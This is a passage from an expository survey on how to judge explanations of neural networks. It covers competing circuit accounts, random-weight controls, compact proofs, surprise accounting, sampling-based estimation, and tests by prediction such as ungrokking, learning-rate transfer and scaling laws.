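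Wu and colleagues concluded that both earlier groups had correctly described individual neurons but missed how they fit together. They picture five points spaced evenly on a sphere in four dimensions. Every rearrangement of the cards shuffles these points among themselves. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of points, so a full set takes 25 neurons. The neurons' contributions add up to a score for each candidate answer that depends only on how it differs from the right answer, and the right answer scores highest.

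This also explained why networks learn one four-dimensional set of matrices much more often than another of the same size, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. The common set needs only five points and 25 neurons, while the rare one needs at least ten points and 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues compared the accounts on the view that a better understanding of a network should allow a shorter proof of its accuracy. They tried to turn each account into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a given network faster than trying all 14,400 pairs, and they applied the programs to 100 networks. The coset account gave a guarantee of 0% for every network. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from the matrix account either, which treats the ReLU step as a black box. Their own account gave a guarantee close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest, an average of 50.4%. Its program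 took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair.

A guarantee near 100% is strong evidence for an account, because a wrong description of the network would be very unlikely to produce it, but a guarantee of 0% is much weaker evidence against one. The coset program had to assume the worst about everything the coset account leaves open, and Wu and colleagues accept that they may have been more pessimistic than necessary. They also claim to understand only about half of their 100 networks, although all of them contain the patterns the two earlier groups reported.

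### Many explanations for one behaviour

The earlier groups disagreed about two accounts. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many accounts could pass the usual tests, using networks small enough to check almost every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It contained 85 circuits that each gave every answer correctly on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations as a combination of logic gates, which makes more than 45,000 explanations in total.

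One neuron can have several interpretations, depending on how much activity counts as "on". For example, a neuron might be very active when both inputs are 0, slightly active when only one is 1, and silent when both are 1. It computes "not both" if any activity counts as "on", and "neither" if only strong activity counts.

Starting from a candidate algorithm and testing it with swaps didn't identify a unique mechanism. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms on the same network and found 159 ways of matching them to its neurons that passed every swap, including some for each algorithm. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Every network had more than one, and choosing the smallest circuit still didn't narrow them to one.

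These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Two of the formulas that the researchers list for one network amount to "at least one, and not both" and "not (both or neither)". They use the same intermediate facts, so most people would call them the same algorithm. Exclusive or also has only four possible inputs, which leaves few cases where an explanation could fail. Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, a task with far more possible inputs, had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

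### Mechanisms in networks that have none

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using an analysis common at the time, they found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gathers similar results in which interpretability methods produced plausible explanations for neural networks with random weights.

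Its own example is an untrained version of the language model BERT, with random weights. The researchers fed it 300 film reviews and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The probe did better than chance, because a random network still turns different words into different patterns, and a classifier can pick up traces of sentiment in them that the network never computes. Other researchers have used sparse autoencoders to find seemingly meaningful features in random transformers. Searches for circuits in small random networks have also succeeded, as have searches that swap values to find a network's hidden algorithm.

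Some mechanistic results are more vulnerable to this problem than others. The modular addition circuit is fairly safe, because a random network can't add modulo 113. It therefore has no accuracy for an ablation to destroy, and there is no reason for its weights to favour five frequencies. Claims that a network "represents" something are much less safe if the only evidence is that a probe can find it.

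These results, together with the dispute over rearrangements, suggest several controls:

- Look for an intervention on which the leading rivals disagree. Measuring whether accuracy depends on the distance between the inputs separates the clock from the pizza, while removing frequencies doesn't.
- Repeat the interventions on a network that can't use the proposed mechanism, as Wu and colleagues did with addition modulo 53.
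- Run the whole analysis on networks of the same design with random weights. Twenty of them are enough for a basic test, because if the trained network were no different from them, it would come out on top only once in 21 times. Cheaper versions randomise a single layer or shuffle the labels.
- Search for other circuits that pass, over several random seeds, and report all of them rather than the first one found.

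Some defenders reply that particular methods failed and better ones will fix the problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* answers that the improvements so far, such as limits on how powerful a probe can be and comparisons with random baselines, are statistical controls. Others hold that a network implements one algorithm, however many candidates there are. Even if that is true, researchers would still need evidence to identify it. Preferring simple explanations, as scientists do elsewhere, removes many candidates, but in the small networks it left more than one.

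The most practical defence is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues describe an exchange in which Makelov and colleagues warned that replacing internal values can activate normally dormant pathways and so give a false picture of the mechanism. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, whose method was being criticised, replied in part that its explanations still allow prediction and control. That is a reasonable defence of the method, but it gives up part of the original claim, because a dormant pathway can be useful for steering a network without having any role in what the network normally does.

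## Measuring how much of the behaviour an explanation covers

If several mechanisms pass the same tests, a score for each would help researchers choose between them. The score must measure more than how well an explanation reproduces the behaviour, because a printout of the network's weights and its update rule would do that perfectly. Jeffares and van der Schaar describe such an explanation as perfect but useless. It is as long as the thing it explains, and the only way to use it is to run the network.

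An explanation also needs to do more than be short and fit the data. To show this, Jeffares and van der Schaar invented an absurd theory in which double descent and grokking both depend on how many of a network's parameters are prime numbers after rounding. In their examples, the number of primes tracked test performance. The theory takes one line to state, but nobody could derive the test accuracy from the number of primes.

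Researchers have proposed three scores for explanations, and neither the printout nor the primes would do well on them. The scores measure how short a proof the explanation allows, how much coincidence it leaves unexplained, and how accurately it predicts the network's average behaviour for a given amount of computation.

### Shorter proofs from better understanding

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned explanations of a network into proofs that it is accurate. They trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention layer, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible sequences.

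The simplest proof is to run the network on every sequence. This gives the exact accuracy, but it takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations and uses no understanding of the network.

The networks attend mostly to large numbers, giving each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, and they copy whatever they attend to. Even a little of this understanding makes a much shorter proof possible. Because attention averages over positions, a sequence of four different numbers behaves like a blend of simpler ones. If the network gets all the simpler versions right, such as 5, 5, 50, 31 and 20, 20, 50, 31, it must also get 5, 20, 50, 31 right. The proof therefore has to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. It takes about $2^{25}$ operations, some four million times fewer, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%.

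To shorten the proof further, Gross and colleagues had to use the whole mechanism. Attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, so the proof can treat many of the smaller numbers as a group. This takes about $2^{21}$ operations and guarantees 70%. When they left out the fact that certain parts of the calculation hardly vary, the guarantee fell to 35% with about the same number of operations. Networks whose attention came closer to depending on size alone got better guarantees from proofs of the same length, which is good evidence that explanations score higher for being true.

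*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to score any causal account of a network, no matter how researchers found it. This method produced the guarantees in the previous section for networks that rearrange cards.

The method's main weakness, as with the coset account, is that a proof has to cover the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose an explanation leaves out 1,000 small effects, each of which moves the output up or down by 0.01. If their directions are unrelated, the total will typically be about 0.3. But unless the proof rules out all of them pointing the same way, it has to allow for a total of 10.

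Gross and colleagues had this problem when they simplified three of the network's weight matrices separately. Each simplification caused only a small error, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up. Their networks had one layer, and errors can combine again at every further layer.

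The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work, concluded in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) that proofs are unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks, because it's hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although everyone expects it. ARC would instead assume no structure until somebody points some out, and then revise the estimate. When ARC explained the same find-the-largest network this way, approximating the errors rather than bounding them, its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the guarantees had.

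### Counting the coincidences that remain

An estimate that may turn out to be wrong needs a different kind of score, and ARC proposed one called surprise accounting. An event with probability $p$ has a surprise of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so ten heads in a row from a fair coin have a surprise of 10 bits. The score for an explanation is

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

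An explanation is better when the sum of two quantities is lower. The first is the surprise of the explanation, which counts how often something in it worked out by coincidence. The second is the surprise given the explanation, which measures how unlikely the behaviour still is once we accept the explanation.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The inputs feed a top half and a bottom half, each with seven AND or OR gates, and a final gate combines the two results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

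With no explanation, TRUE and FALSE are equally likely in each of the 256 cases, so the total surprise is 256 bits. A brute-force proof would have to check all 256 cases, so by this measure it is no better than no explanation.

The first observation is that the final gate is an OR. Specifying this takes 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three times out of four, so the remaining surprise falls to $256 \times \log_2(1/0.75)$, or about 106.25 bits.

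The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Every connection in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. Where the eight inputs enter, exactly one connection of each pair has a NOT gate. After that, either both have one or neither does. There are 15 pairs, so describing this pattern takes 15 bits. The two halves therefore start with exactly opposite values, a correlation of −1. If the AND and OR gates are random, the correlation halves at each of the three layers, which leaves −0.125 between the inputs to the final gate. The chance of TRUE rises to 0.78125, and the remaining surprise falls to about 91.17 bits.

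Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. There are seven such pairs, which add 7 bits. The bottom half now always gives the opposite result to the top half, and one of two opposites must be TRUE, so no surprise remains.

| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
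| Final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOT gates is an essential part of the final explanation, but on its own it lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit. Someone who kept only the steps that clearly lowered the total could easily discard it.

The accounting is finished when the total surprise equals the amount of optimisation used to produce the behaviour. Optimisation is also measured in bits, so picking the best of 1,024 candidates counts as 10. The circuit's maker chose the top half at random, copied it in negated form to make the bottom half, and joined the two with an OR gate. These steps fixed the same 23 choices that the explanation lists, so there is no reason to expect a better explanation. By the same rule, a list of memorised answers is a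 good enough explanation when no other explanation has a lower total.

A serious objection is that the numbers depend on an arbitrary reference class, the set of circuits that this one might have been. ARC counts 1 bit for each pair of NOT positions because it assumes that a NOT gate is as likely to be present as absent. Suppose that circuits of this kind have a NOT gate in only one position out of ten. The eight places where exactly one of a pair has a NOT gate are then more surprising, and the whole pattern takes about 22 bits instead of 15. The total in the third row rises to about 114, so noticing the pattern now makes the explanation worse. The complete explanation takes about 30 bits, still far fewer than the others. Small differences between explanations therefore mean very little, because a change of reference class can reverse them, though large differences can remain.

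We can answer this question for the circuit by asking its maker. It is natural to compare a trained network with the other networks that training might have produced, but nobody knows how to count the bits of optimisation in a training run. The number of bits needed to store the weights is only an upper limit on that number.

### Competing with random samples

ARC has since worked more with a score that is easier to measure. The usual way to estimate a network's accuracy is to run it on random inputs. If the network is right 95% of the time, an estimate from 1,000 inputs will typically be off by about 0.7 percentage points. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC proposed the matching sampling principle, the conjecture that, given a suitable explanation of a network's structure, there is always a way to calculate an estimate at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computing.

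Under the principle, an explanation has to save computation but doesn't have to be short. It can be about as long as the network's list of weights. Suppose a network fails only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of failure is then $10^{-18}$, and estimating that probability by sampling would take roughly $10^{18}$ runs. Someone who knew the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million runs in total.

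The estimate must also be "mechanistic", meaning it must follow from the network's structure and can't assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. For example, suppose there is reason to expect an average output of 0 over a billion possible inputs, but the network outputs 1 on all hundred inputs tested. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimate would count only those hundred outputs, giving an average of one ten-millionth, until someone supplies a structural reason to expect more. In June 2026, ARC researcher Mike Winer wrote that the group still had no clear definition of "mechanistic".

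An explanation could produce an accurate estimate just by including the answer. To prevent this, ARC requires the estimates to be accurate on average over questions about the network, chosen at random from a set too large for the explanation to list every answer.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, improved on sampling as a way to estimate the average output of networks with random weights. Their method starts from a calculation that is easy for one neuron. If the input to a ReLU follows the standard bell curve, its average output is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399. A thousand random inputs would give this number only to within about 0.02. In a wide network, each neuron in the next layer adds up many such outputs, so its input again nearly follows a bell curve, and the calculation can continue layer by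 layer. The method also tracks departures from the bell curve. Tracking more of them makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

They proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, their method is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling over a ten-million-fold range of compute, sometimes with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did especially well on rare outputs, which sampling usually misses.

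The method needs less arithmetic than sampling, but its unoptimised code often ran more slowly. It also breaks down as networks get deeper, according to AIcrowd, which hosts a contest to improve on it. The most important limit is that a random network hasn't learned anything. Training can make particular departures from the bell curve much larger, and the method would need a way to identify which ones to track. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the inductive step, following what training adds, to be much harder.

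### From ten parameters to 432

ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, shows how much harder this is. One family consists of recurrent networks trained to read a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has ten parameters and has to find the smaller of two numbers. The difference between its two output scores is a linear function of the inputs in each of six wedge-shaped regions. In four regions, the function's coefficients guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the coefficients would have to be equal for perfect accuracy, and they are equal to within about one part in 2,000. The network should therefore be wrong on about one input in 13,000, which is very close to its measured error rate. Estimating the error rate that accurately by sampling would have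 taken tens of thousands of runs.

The total surprise of this explanation is about 40 bits, of which 14 are for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparing the coefficients in four regions, and 22 for their near-equality in the other two. Training plausibly supplied that much optimisation, so ARC considers the network fully understood.

The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of regions to check, and its estimate roughly matched the result from sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure than it was about the previous one.

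Researchers have so far explained only part of a network with 432 parameters that reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They worked out what five of its 16 neurons do. For example, one neuron approximately stores the largest number seen before the latest one, and others respond to the largest number with a particular position left out. The researchers extended this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. In the trained network, though, most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that they couldn't untangle. They also couldn't use what they knew to estimate the trained network's accuracy in a way that was competitive with sampling.

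ARC challenged readers to produce such an estimate. Martin Keane worked out which ReLUs are active at each step, which turns the network into a series of linear steps that are much easier to analyse. But Keane wasn't sure that this was what ARC had asked for, and ARC had announced no solution on its blog by November 2026. Winer wrote in a June overview that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial case of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate. Winer would consider it "a huge red flag" if ARC kept failing on simple models.

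The networks people use have billions of parameters or more. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, notes that anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated maths problems, but nobody can predict the rate by analysing how the model works. Christiano thinks it very likely that good explanations exist for all such behaviour, but sees a less than 50% chance that finding them is not much harder than training the network. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time.

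### Whether a person has to be able to follow it

None of the three scores requires anyone to understand the explanation. ARC expects that explanations of large networks may be as incomprehensible as the networks themselves, and intends for a program to read them. *Low probability estimation*, a summary of a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, suggests that the matching sampling principle could formally define mechanistic interpretability. *AlgZoo* is more cautious and describes ARC's approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not "interpretability".

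Many people would say that an explanation nobody can follow doesn't count as an explanation. If it is unreadable and as long as the weights, we learn no more about general principles from it than from a printout of the weights. For the footbridge, a program might correctly predict from the blueprints that 101 walkers will make it sway. From the equation, an engineer can also see that twice the damping allows twice the crowd. The engineer could discover this by running the program on many blueprints, but the program wouldn't have explained it.

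On the other hand, an explanation that is easy to follow can be wrong or badly incomplete without anyone noticing. The account of the 432-parameter network is readable and even led to a better network, but only the attempt to estimate the accuracy showed how much was missing. A large network may also have no complete explanation short enough for a person to read, in which case insisting on readability means accepting partial explanations.

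Some large interpretability teams have accepted this. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems of more direct practical use. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar shift at Anthropic, away from a long-term plan to understand networks fully through interpretable components.

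Which requirement matters more depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who needs to know how often one network will fail can use an unreadable explanation if its estimates are reliable. But people want double descent and grokking explained so that they can learn something that applies to many networks. They can't learn that from an explanation no one can follow, and an accuracy score for one trained network doesn't measure whether they have learned it.

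## Testing whether the explanation predicts new cases

An explanation that holds for many networks should also apply to networks that nobody has trained yet. Researchers can therefore test any explanation, whether it is a theorem, a circuit or a toy model, by using it to predict how a new network will behave, then training that network and checking the prediction.

Most people are more impressed by a theory that correctly predicts new results than by one that fits results its inventors already had. Philosophers have argued since the 1840s about whether this preference is justified. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result must be true, and John Stuart Mill replied that such successes were good for impressing "the ignorant vulgar".

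### Why fitting old results is weaker evidence

Suppose that footbridges start to sway at about 100 walkers for each unit of damping, but that the figure for any one bridge can be off by 100 because crowds differ. Four bridges with 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of damping start to sway at 200, 100, 400 and 300 walkers. A cubic curve can pass through all four points, while the best straight line misses them by up to 120 walkers. For a fifth bridge with 5 units of damping, the line predicts 400 walkers, not far from the expected 500, but the cubic predicts minus 1,000.

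The cubic has overfitted. It follows the accidents of four crowds, much as a network can memorise wrong labels. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, argue that this risk is the key to the difference between prediction and accommodation. A theorist who builds a theory to fit some observations may have fitted their accidents too, but that worry mostly goes away if the theory is also right about observations the theorist didn't use. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when the theorist does nothing to guard against overfitting. An engineer who had good reasons to insist on a straight line from the start, or who kept one bridge aside as a check, would have much less reason to worry about it.

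On this view, it doesn't matter much when somebody made the observation. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, notes that early writers commonly distinguished prediction from accommodation by whether the theory came before the observation, but many later writers ask whether the theorist built the theory to fit the observation. Astronomers had known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit for decades, but it could still count as a prediction of Einstein's theory of gravity if Einstein didn't use it to construct the theory. By the same rule, researchers can test a new theory of double descent on the experiments of 2019 if they didn't build the theory to fit them. But every theorist in the field has seen the curves from those experiments, and people can adjust a theory, without noticing, to fit what they already know.

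Data can also be good evidence for a claim chosen to accommodate them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Colin Howson, in which someone estimates the share of black tickets in an urn by drawing tickets and putting each one back. If 300 of 1,000 draws are black, the data strongly support the claim that about 30% of the tickets are black, even though the claim was derived from them. A network's measured accuracy is a claim of this kind, and it is no weaker because researchers counted the right answers first.

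John Worrall's account explains why the urn is an easy case. We already know how such draws work, so we only need the data to estimate one number. Physicists can likewise calculate the wavelength of sodium light from the bands of light and dark in a two-slit experiment. The bands support that wavelength if we already have reason to think that light is a wave, but they are not evidence that light is a wave. Similarly, when researchers fit a formula to their training runs, the runs support the fitted numbers, provided that something else supports the formula.

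A thought experiment by Patrick Maher shows what prediction adds. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another writes down all hundred results in advance and gets the first 99 right. We would believe the second person about the last toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses by luck is less than one in $10^{29}$, so they must have some method. Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses alternate between tails and heads. Now we trust both people about equally, because anyone can see the pattern.

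Prediction helps most when the parts of an explanation might be unrelated, each added to cover one more observation, and less when there is other evidence that the parts belong together. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, report that even philosophers who favour prediction mostly accept that evidence an explanation was built to fit gives it some support.

### Counting the primes in a network

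A good fit can be weak evidence for a theory. Jeffares and van der Schaar illustrate this with the theory that prime numbers cause double descent and grokking. They averaged their results over ten random seeds and found a close fit, even though counting primes doesn't use the test labels. They also supplied a mock mechanism, in which hidden arithmetic symmetries in the training data subtly favour prime weights.

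The real reason is that neither 0 nor 1 is prime, so a positive parameter can't count as prime until it reaches 1.5 and rounds to 2. In the grokking experiment, most parameters start within about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of zero for a layer with $n$ parameters. For 10,000 parameters, that is between −0.01 and 0.01, so they all round to zero. Some grow past 1.5 later in training, at about the time test accuracy rises. In the double descent experiment, larger networks also have more parameters that could be prime.

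This theory would pass some tests that look like predictions. If somebody repeats the grokking experiment with an eleventh seed, the number of primes will probably rise with test accuracy again. But this run would hardly be a new case, because whatever produced the coincidence in the first ten runs is still there.

A more useful test changes the number of primes without changing the network's outputs. In a network with ReLUs, one can multiply all the weights and offsets going into a hidden layer by 100 and divide the weights coming out of it by 100. The outputs stay exactly the same, but many parameters that used to round to zero now round to other integers. Since accuracy stays the same when the number of primes changes, the primes don't affect it. The same test rules out the size of the weights, which determines the number of primes, as a direct cause of a finished network's accuracy. The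 size of the weights can still affect training, and one of the better explanations of grokking depends on that effect.

### How much a correct prediction is worth

A correct prediction is strong evidence if it would probably have failed had the explanation been wrong. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test with this property severe. Predictions about neural networks differ a great deal in severity:

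| What the explanation predicts | Example | How easily a wrong explanation could pass |
|---|---|---|
| The direction of an effect | Less weight decay will delay grokking | Very easily, since a coin toss is right half the time |
| A new kind of behaviour | A network that has grokked will get worse again on less data | With difficulty, if no rival implies the behaviour |
| A number within the studied range | The loss of a model between two measured sizes | Easily, if any smooth curve gives nearly the same number |
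| A number outside the studied range | The loss of a model far larger than any measured one | With difficulty, if rival curves separate there |

Numerical predictions are generally stronger because they can be wrong in more ways, but a new behaviour that nobody expected can be better evidence than a number that every rival also gets right. For a bridge with 2.5 units of damping, the cubic curve, the straight line and the true rule all give 250 walkers, so a test there would confirm all three. At 5 units they give −1,000, 400 and 500 respectively, so testing one bridge is enough to rule out the cubic. Alan Musgrave counted a prediction as novel only if the best competing theory doesn't imply it.

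### Networks that lose what they had learned

Grokking provides one of the best examples of a predicted new behaviour. In Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, the starting point is that two circuits compete inside the network. One memorises the training answers, and the other uses a general method, such as the clock algorithm for modular addition. Training minimises

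$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}P^2,$$

where $L_{\text{answers}}$ measures how poor the network's answers are, $P$ is the overall size of its weights, and $\alpha$ is the strength of weight decay.

Once the network gets every training answer right, it can still lower the first term by giving the right answers higher scores. But higher scores require larger weights, which raise the second term. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same scores with smaller weights, and training gradually shifts weight towards the more efficient circuit. If the general circuit is more efficient but develops more slowly, the network will memorise first and generalise later.

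Varma and colleagues checked this reasoning in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables. The general table was right on all the data, while the other was right only on the training data and needed twice as much weight. Training adjusted only how strongly each table counted. Grokking appeared when the general table needed less weight and was slower to learn. When they made it need more weight than the other table, test loss stayed high, and when both tables developed at the same speed, test loss fell immediately. This shows that these conditions are sufficient for grokking, but the researchers had built them in by hand.

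The new predictions come from how efficiency depends on the amount of training data. A memorising circuit needs more weight for every example it stores, while a general circuit handles new examples with no extra weight. Suppose that memorising takes 1 unit of weight for every 100 examples and the general method takes 10 units in total. Memorising then needs less weight than the general method below 1,000 examples and more above. Real circuits should have a similar crossover point, which Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size.

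The first experiment measured separately how large the weights had to be for each method to produce the same scores. Networks trained on random labels, which could only memorise, needed larger weights when the dataset was bigger, as predicted, while networks that used almost only the general method did not. The results varied a lot between random seeds, and some memorising networks were more efficient than some general ones.

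Varma and colleagues also predicted a stranger effect, which they call ungrokking. If a network that has already grokked continues to train on fewer examples than the critical number, memorising becomes more efficient than the general method. The network should then go back to memorising, even though the general method still gets every remaining example right.

To test this prediction, they trained one-layer transformers on all 12,769 sums modulo 113, then continued training on small subsets. With smaller subsets, test accuracy dropped sharply to nearly zero, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. Changing the strength of weight decay hardly affected the subset size at which the drop occurred. They had predicted this too, because stronger weight decay increases the penalty on both circuits in the same proportion. The drop, called ungrokking, also appeared in many of the nine other arithmetic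 and rearrangement tasks they tried, although in some of them the subset size at which it occurred depended on weight decay.

Researchers had long known that networks forget old tasks when they train on new ones, so forgetting alone is not surprising. But that usually involves new examples, and here the researchers only removed examples. Ordinary forgetting also doesn't explain a sharp threshold that doesn't depend on weight decay. The prime-number theory would probably fail here as well. In a run that Varma and colleagues picked at random, the overall size of the weights peaked by step 200, and test loss only started to fall at about step 3,500, after the weights had shrunk. The number of primes would probably have been falling when, according to the theory, it should have been rising.

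Their last prediction is much weaker. Near the critical size, the two circuits are about equally efficient, so a network might settle on a mixture and reach only middling test accuracy, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. They trained ten networks at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least 6 of the 200 clearly semi-grokked by the end of training, including one with a test accuracy of 83%. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before generalising fully, and the researchers suspect that some of the six would have done the same with more time.

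The paper acknowledges that its theory doesn't strictly imply semi-grokking. The theory allows one circuit to dominate every time, so finding no semi-grokking in 200 runs wouldn't have counted against it. Semi-grokking is therefore better described as a discovery the theory prompted than as a successful test of it.

The explanation is less successful with the critical size. A network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 examples to reach roughly 70% test accuracy, while networks that had already grokked kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. If the critical size depended only on the efficiency of the two circuits, both kinds of network should reach the same accuracy on the same amount of data. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting values and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

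The explanation also relies on weight decay, but grokking can occur without it. Varma and colleagues suggest that in those cases some other effect, such as a tendency of gradient descent to find simpler solutions, plays the same role. That may be right, but they added this suggestion to fit a known exception, so it needs its own test. They also don't know why the general circuit develops slowly or why the delay grows so steeply on smaller datasets. Even with these gaps, ungrokking is good evidence that competition between circuits is part of the explanation, at least for small networks with weight decay on tasks of this kind.

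### Learning rates that carry over to wider networks

Theorists have had a clear quantitative success in choosing learning rates. Trying many learning rates on the largest networks takes too much compute, so engineers would like to find the best rate on a narrow network and reuse it on a wide one. Under the usual settings, however, the best learning rate falls as networks get wider.

A single neuron shows roughly why. Suppose it adds up $N$ inputs of about size 1. The optimiser Adam moves each weight by about the learning rate, and the moves tend to line up with the inputs, so one step changes the neuron's total by about $N$ times the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.001, the change is about 0.1 for 100 inputs and 10 for 10,000. To keep the change the same as $N$ grows, the learning rate for these weights must be proportional to $1/N$.

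Simon and colleagues describe how Greg Yang and others worked this out for whole networks. They write the learning rate as

$$\eta = \eta_0 \, N^{c},$$

where $N$ is now the width of the network and $\eta_0$ doesn't depend on it, and ask which exponents $c$ let an infinitely wide network learn without blowing up. The possible answers lead to either the lazy limit or the feature-learning one. The scaling that leads to feature learning is called the maximal update parameterisation, and it implies that the best $\eta_0$ should settle down as networks get wider.

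Yang and colleagues tested this in 2022 by training transformers of different widths on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. With the usual scaling, the best learning rate fell as width increased. With the new scaling, it stayed nearly constant, so a search on narrow networks found a nearly optimal value for wide ones. This prediction applies outside the studied range and differs from the rival prediction based on the usual scaling.

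However, the theory doesn't fully explain why this works so well. It describes what happens as the width goes to infinity, but engineers use networks whose width is far smaller than their datasets. They need the best $\eta_0$ to settle quickly as the width grows. Suppose that at width $N$ it differs from its limit by a fraction $100/N$. A search at width 1,000 would then be off by 10%, whereas a fraction of $10/\sqrt{N}$ would put it off by 32%. Both rates are compatible with the same limit. Simon and colleagues cite later work suggesting that a few statistics of the network settle quickly and largely determine the best learning rate, but they describe this as a step towards closing the gap.

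The theory also doesn't predict $\eta_0$, which has to be found by trial and error. It explains how the best learning rate changes with width, but not why a particular learning rate is best.

A similar rule for the batch size, the number of examples the network uses for each update, shows a theory first accommodating a known result and then predicting a new one. Practitioners had noticed that doubling both the batch size and the learning rate leaves training by stochastic gradient descent almost unchanged, for the same total number of examples. Theorists then derived this rule by treating the updates as small steps of a continuous random process. Malladi and colleagues extended the approach to adaptive optimisers such as Adam and found that the learning rate should grow only with the square root of the batch size, so four times the batch size calls for twice the learning rate. Experiments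 could easily have contradicted this prediction, whereas the original rule was known before anyone derived it.

### Forecasting the loss without explaining it

Some of the most successful forecasts in deep learning come with hardly any explanation. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to measurements, for how test loss falls as models get more compute, data or parameters. A simple one is

$$L = a\,C^{-b},$$

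where $C$ is the amount of compute, and researchers find $a$ and $b$ by training smaller models. If $b$ is 0.05, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%.

Researchers have fitted a law of this kind to models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and used it to predict the loss of two training runs from experiments that took 300 times less compute. Hardly any theory of deep learning makes predictions as useful to engineers. But like Balmer's formula for hydrogen, the law doesn't explain its own form or the value of its exponent.

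Simon and colleagues write that "we still do not know" what determines the exponent. Some theorists trace it to the number of independent ways in which the data vary. Halving the distance between neighbouring examples takes 4 times as many examples in two dimensions and 1,024 times as many in ten, so a model that relies on nearby examples improves more slowly when the data vary in more ways. Others suggest that a model learns many separate skills, the most common first, and that the exponent depends on how quickly skills become rarer. Superposition is a third candidate, and the architecture and the optimiser may matter too.

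Several of these accounts can explain a power law, so we can't tell which is right just by observing that the loss follows one. Predicting the exponent would be a far more informative test. A theorist would have to measure some property of the data, calculate the exponent from it, and only then look at the training runs. Since the data, architecture and optimiser may all affect the exponent, a wrong theory is unlikely to predict it correctly across many settings.

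In April 2026, Simon and colleagues wrote that no framework could yet do this reliably across realistic settings. They cited a 2026 paper by Cagnetta and colleagues as a sign that the field had begun to move in that direction. Theorists can already derive scaling laws for simplified models, including networks in the lazy regime, but the exponents of ordinary language models remain largely unexplained.

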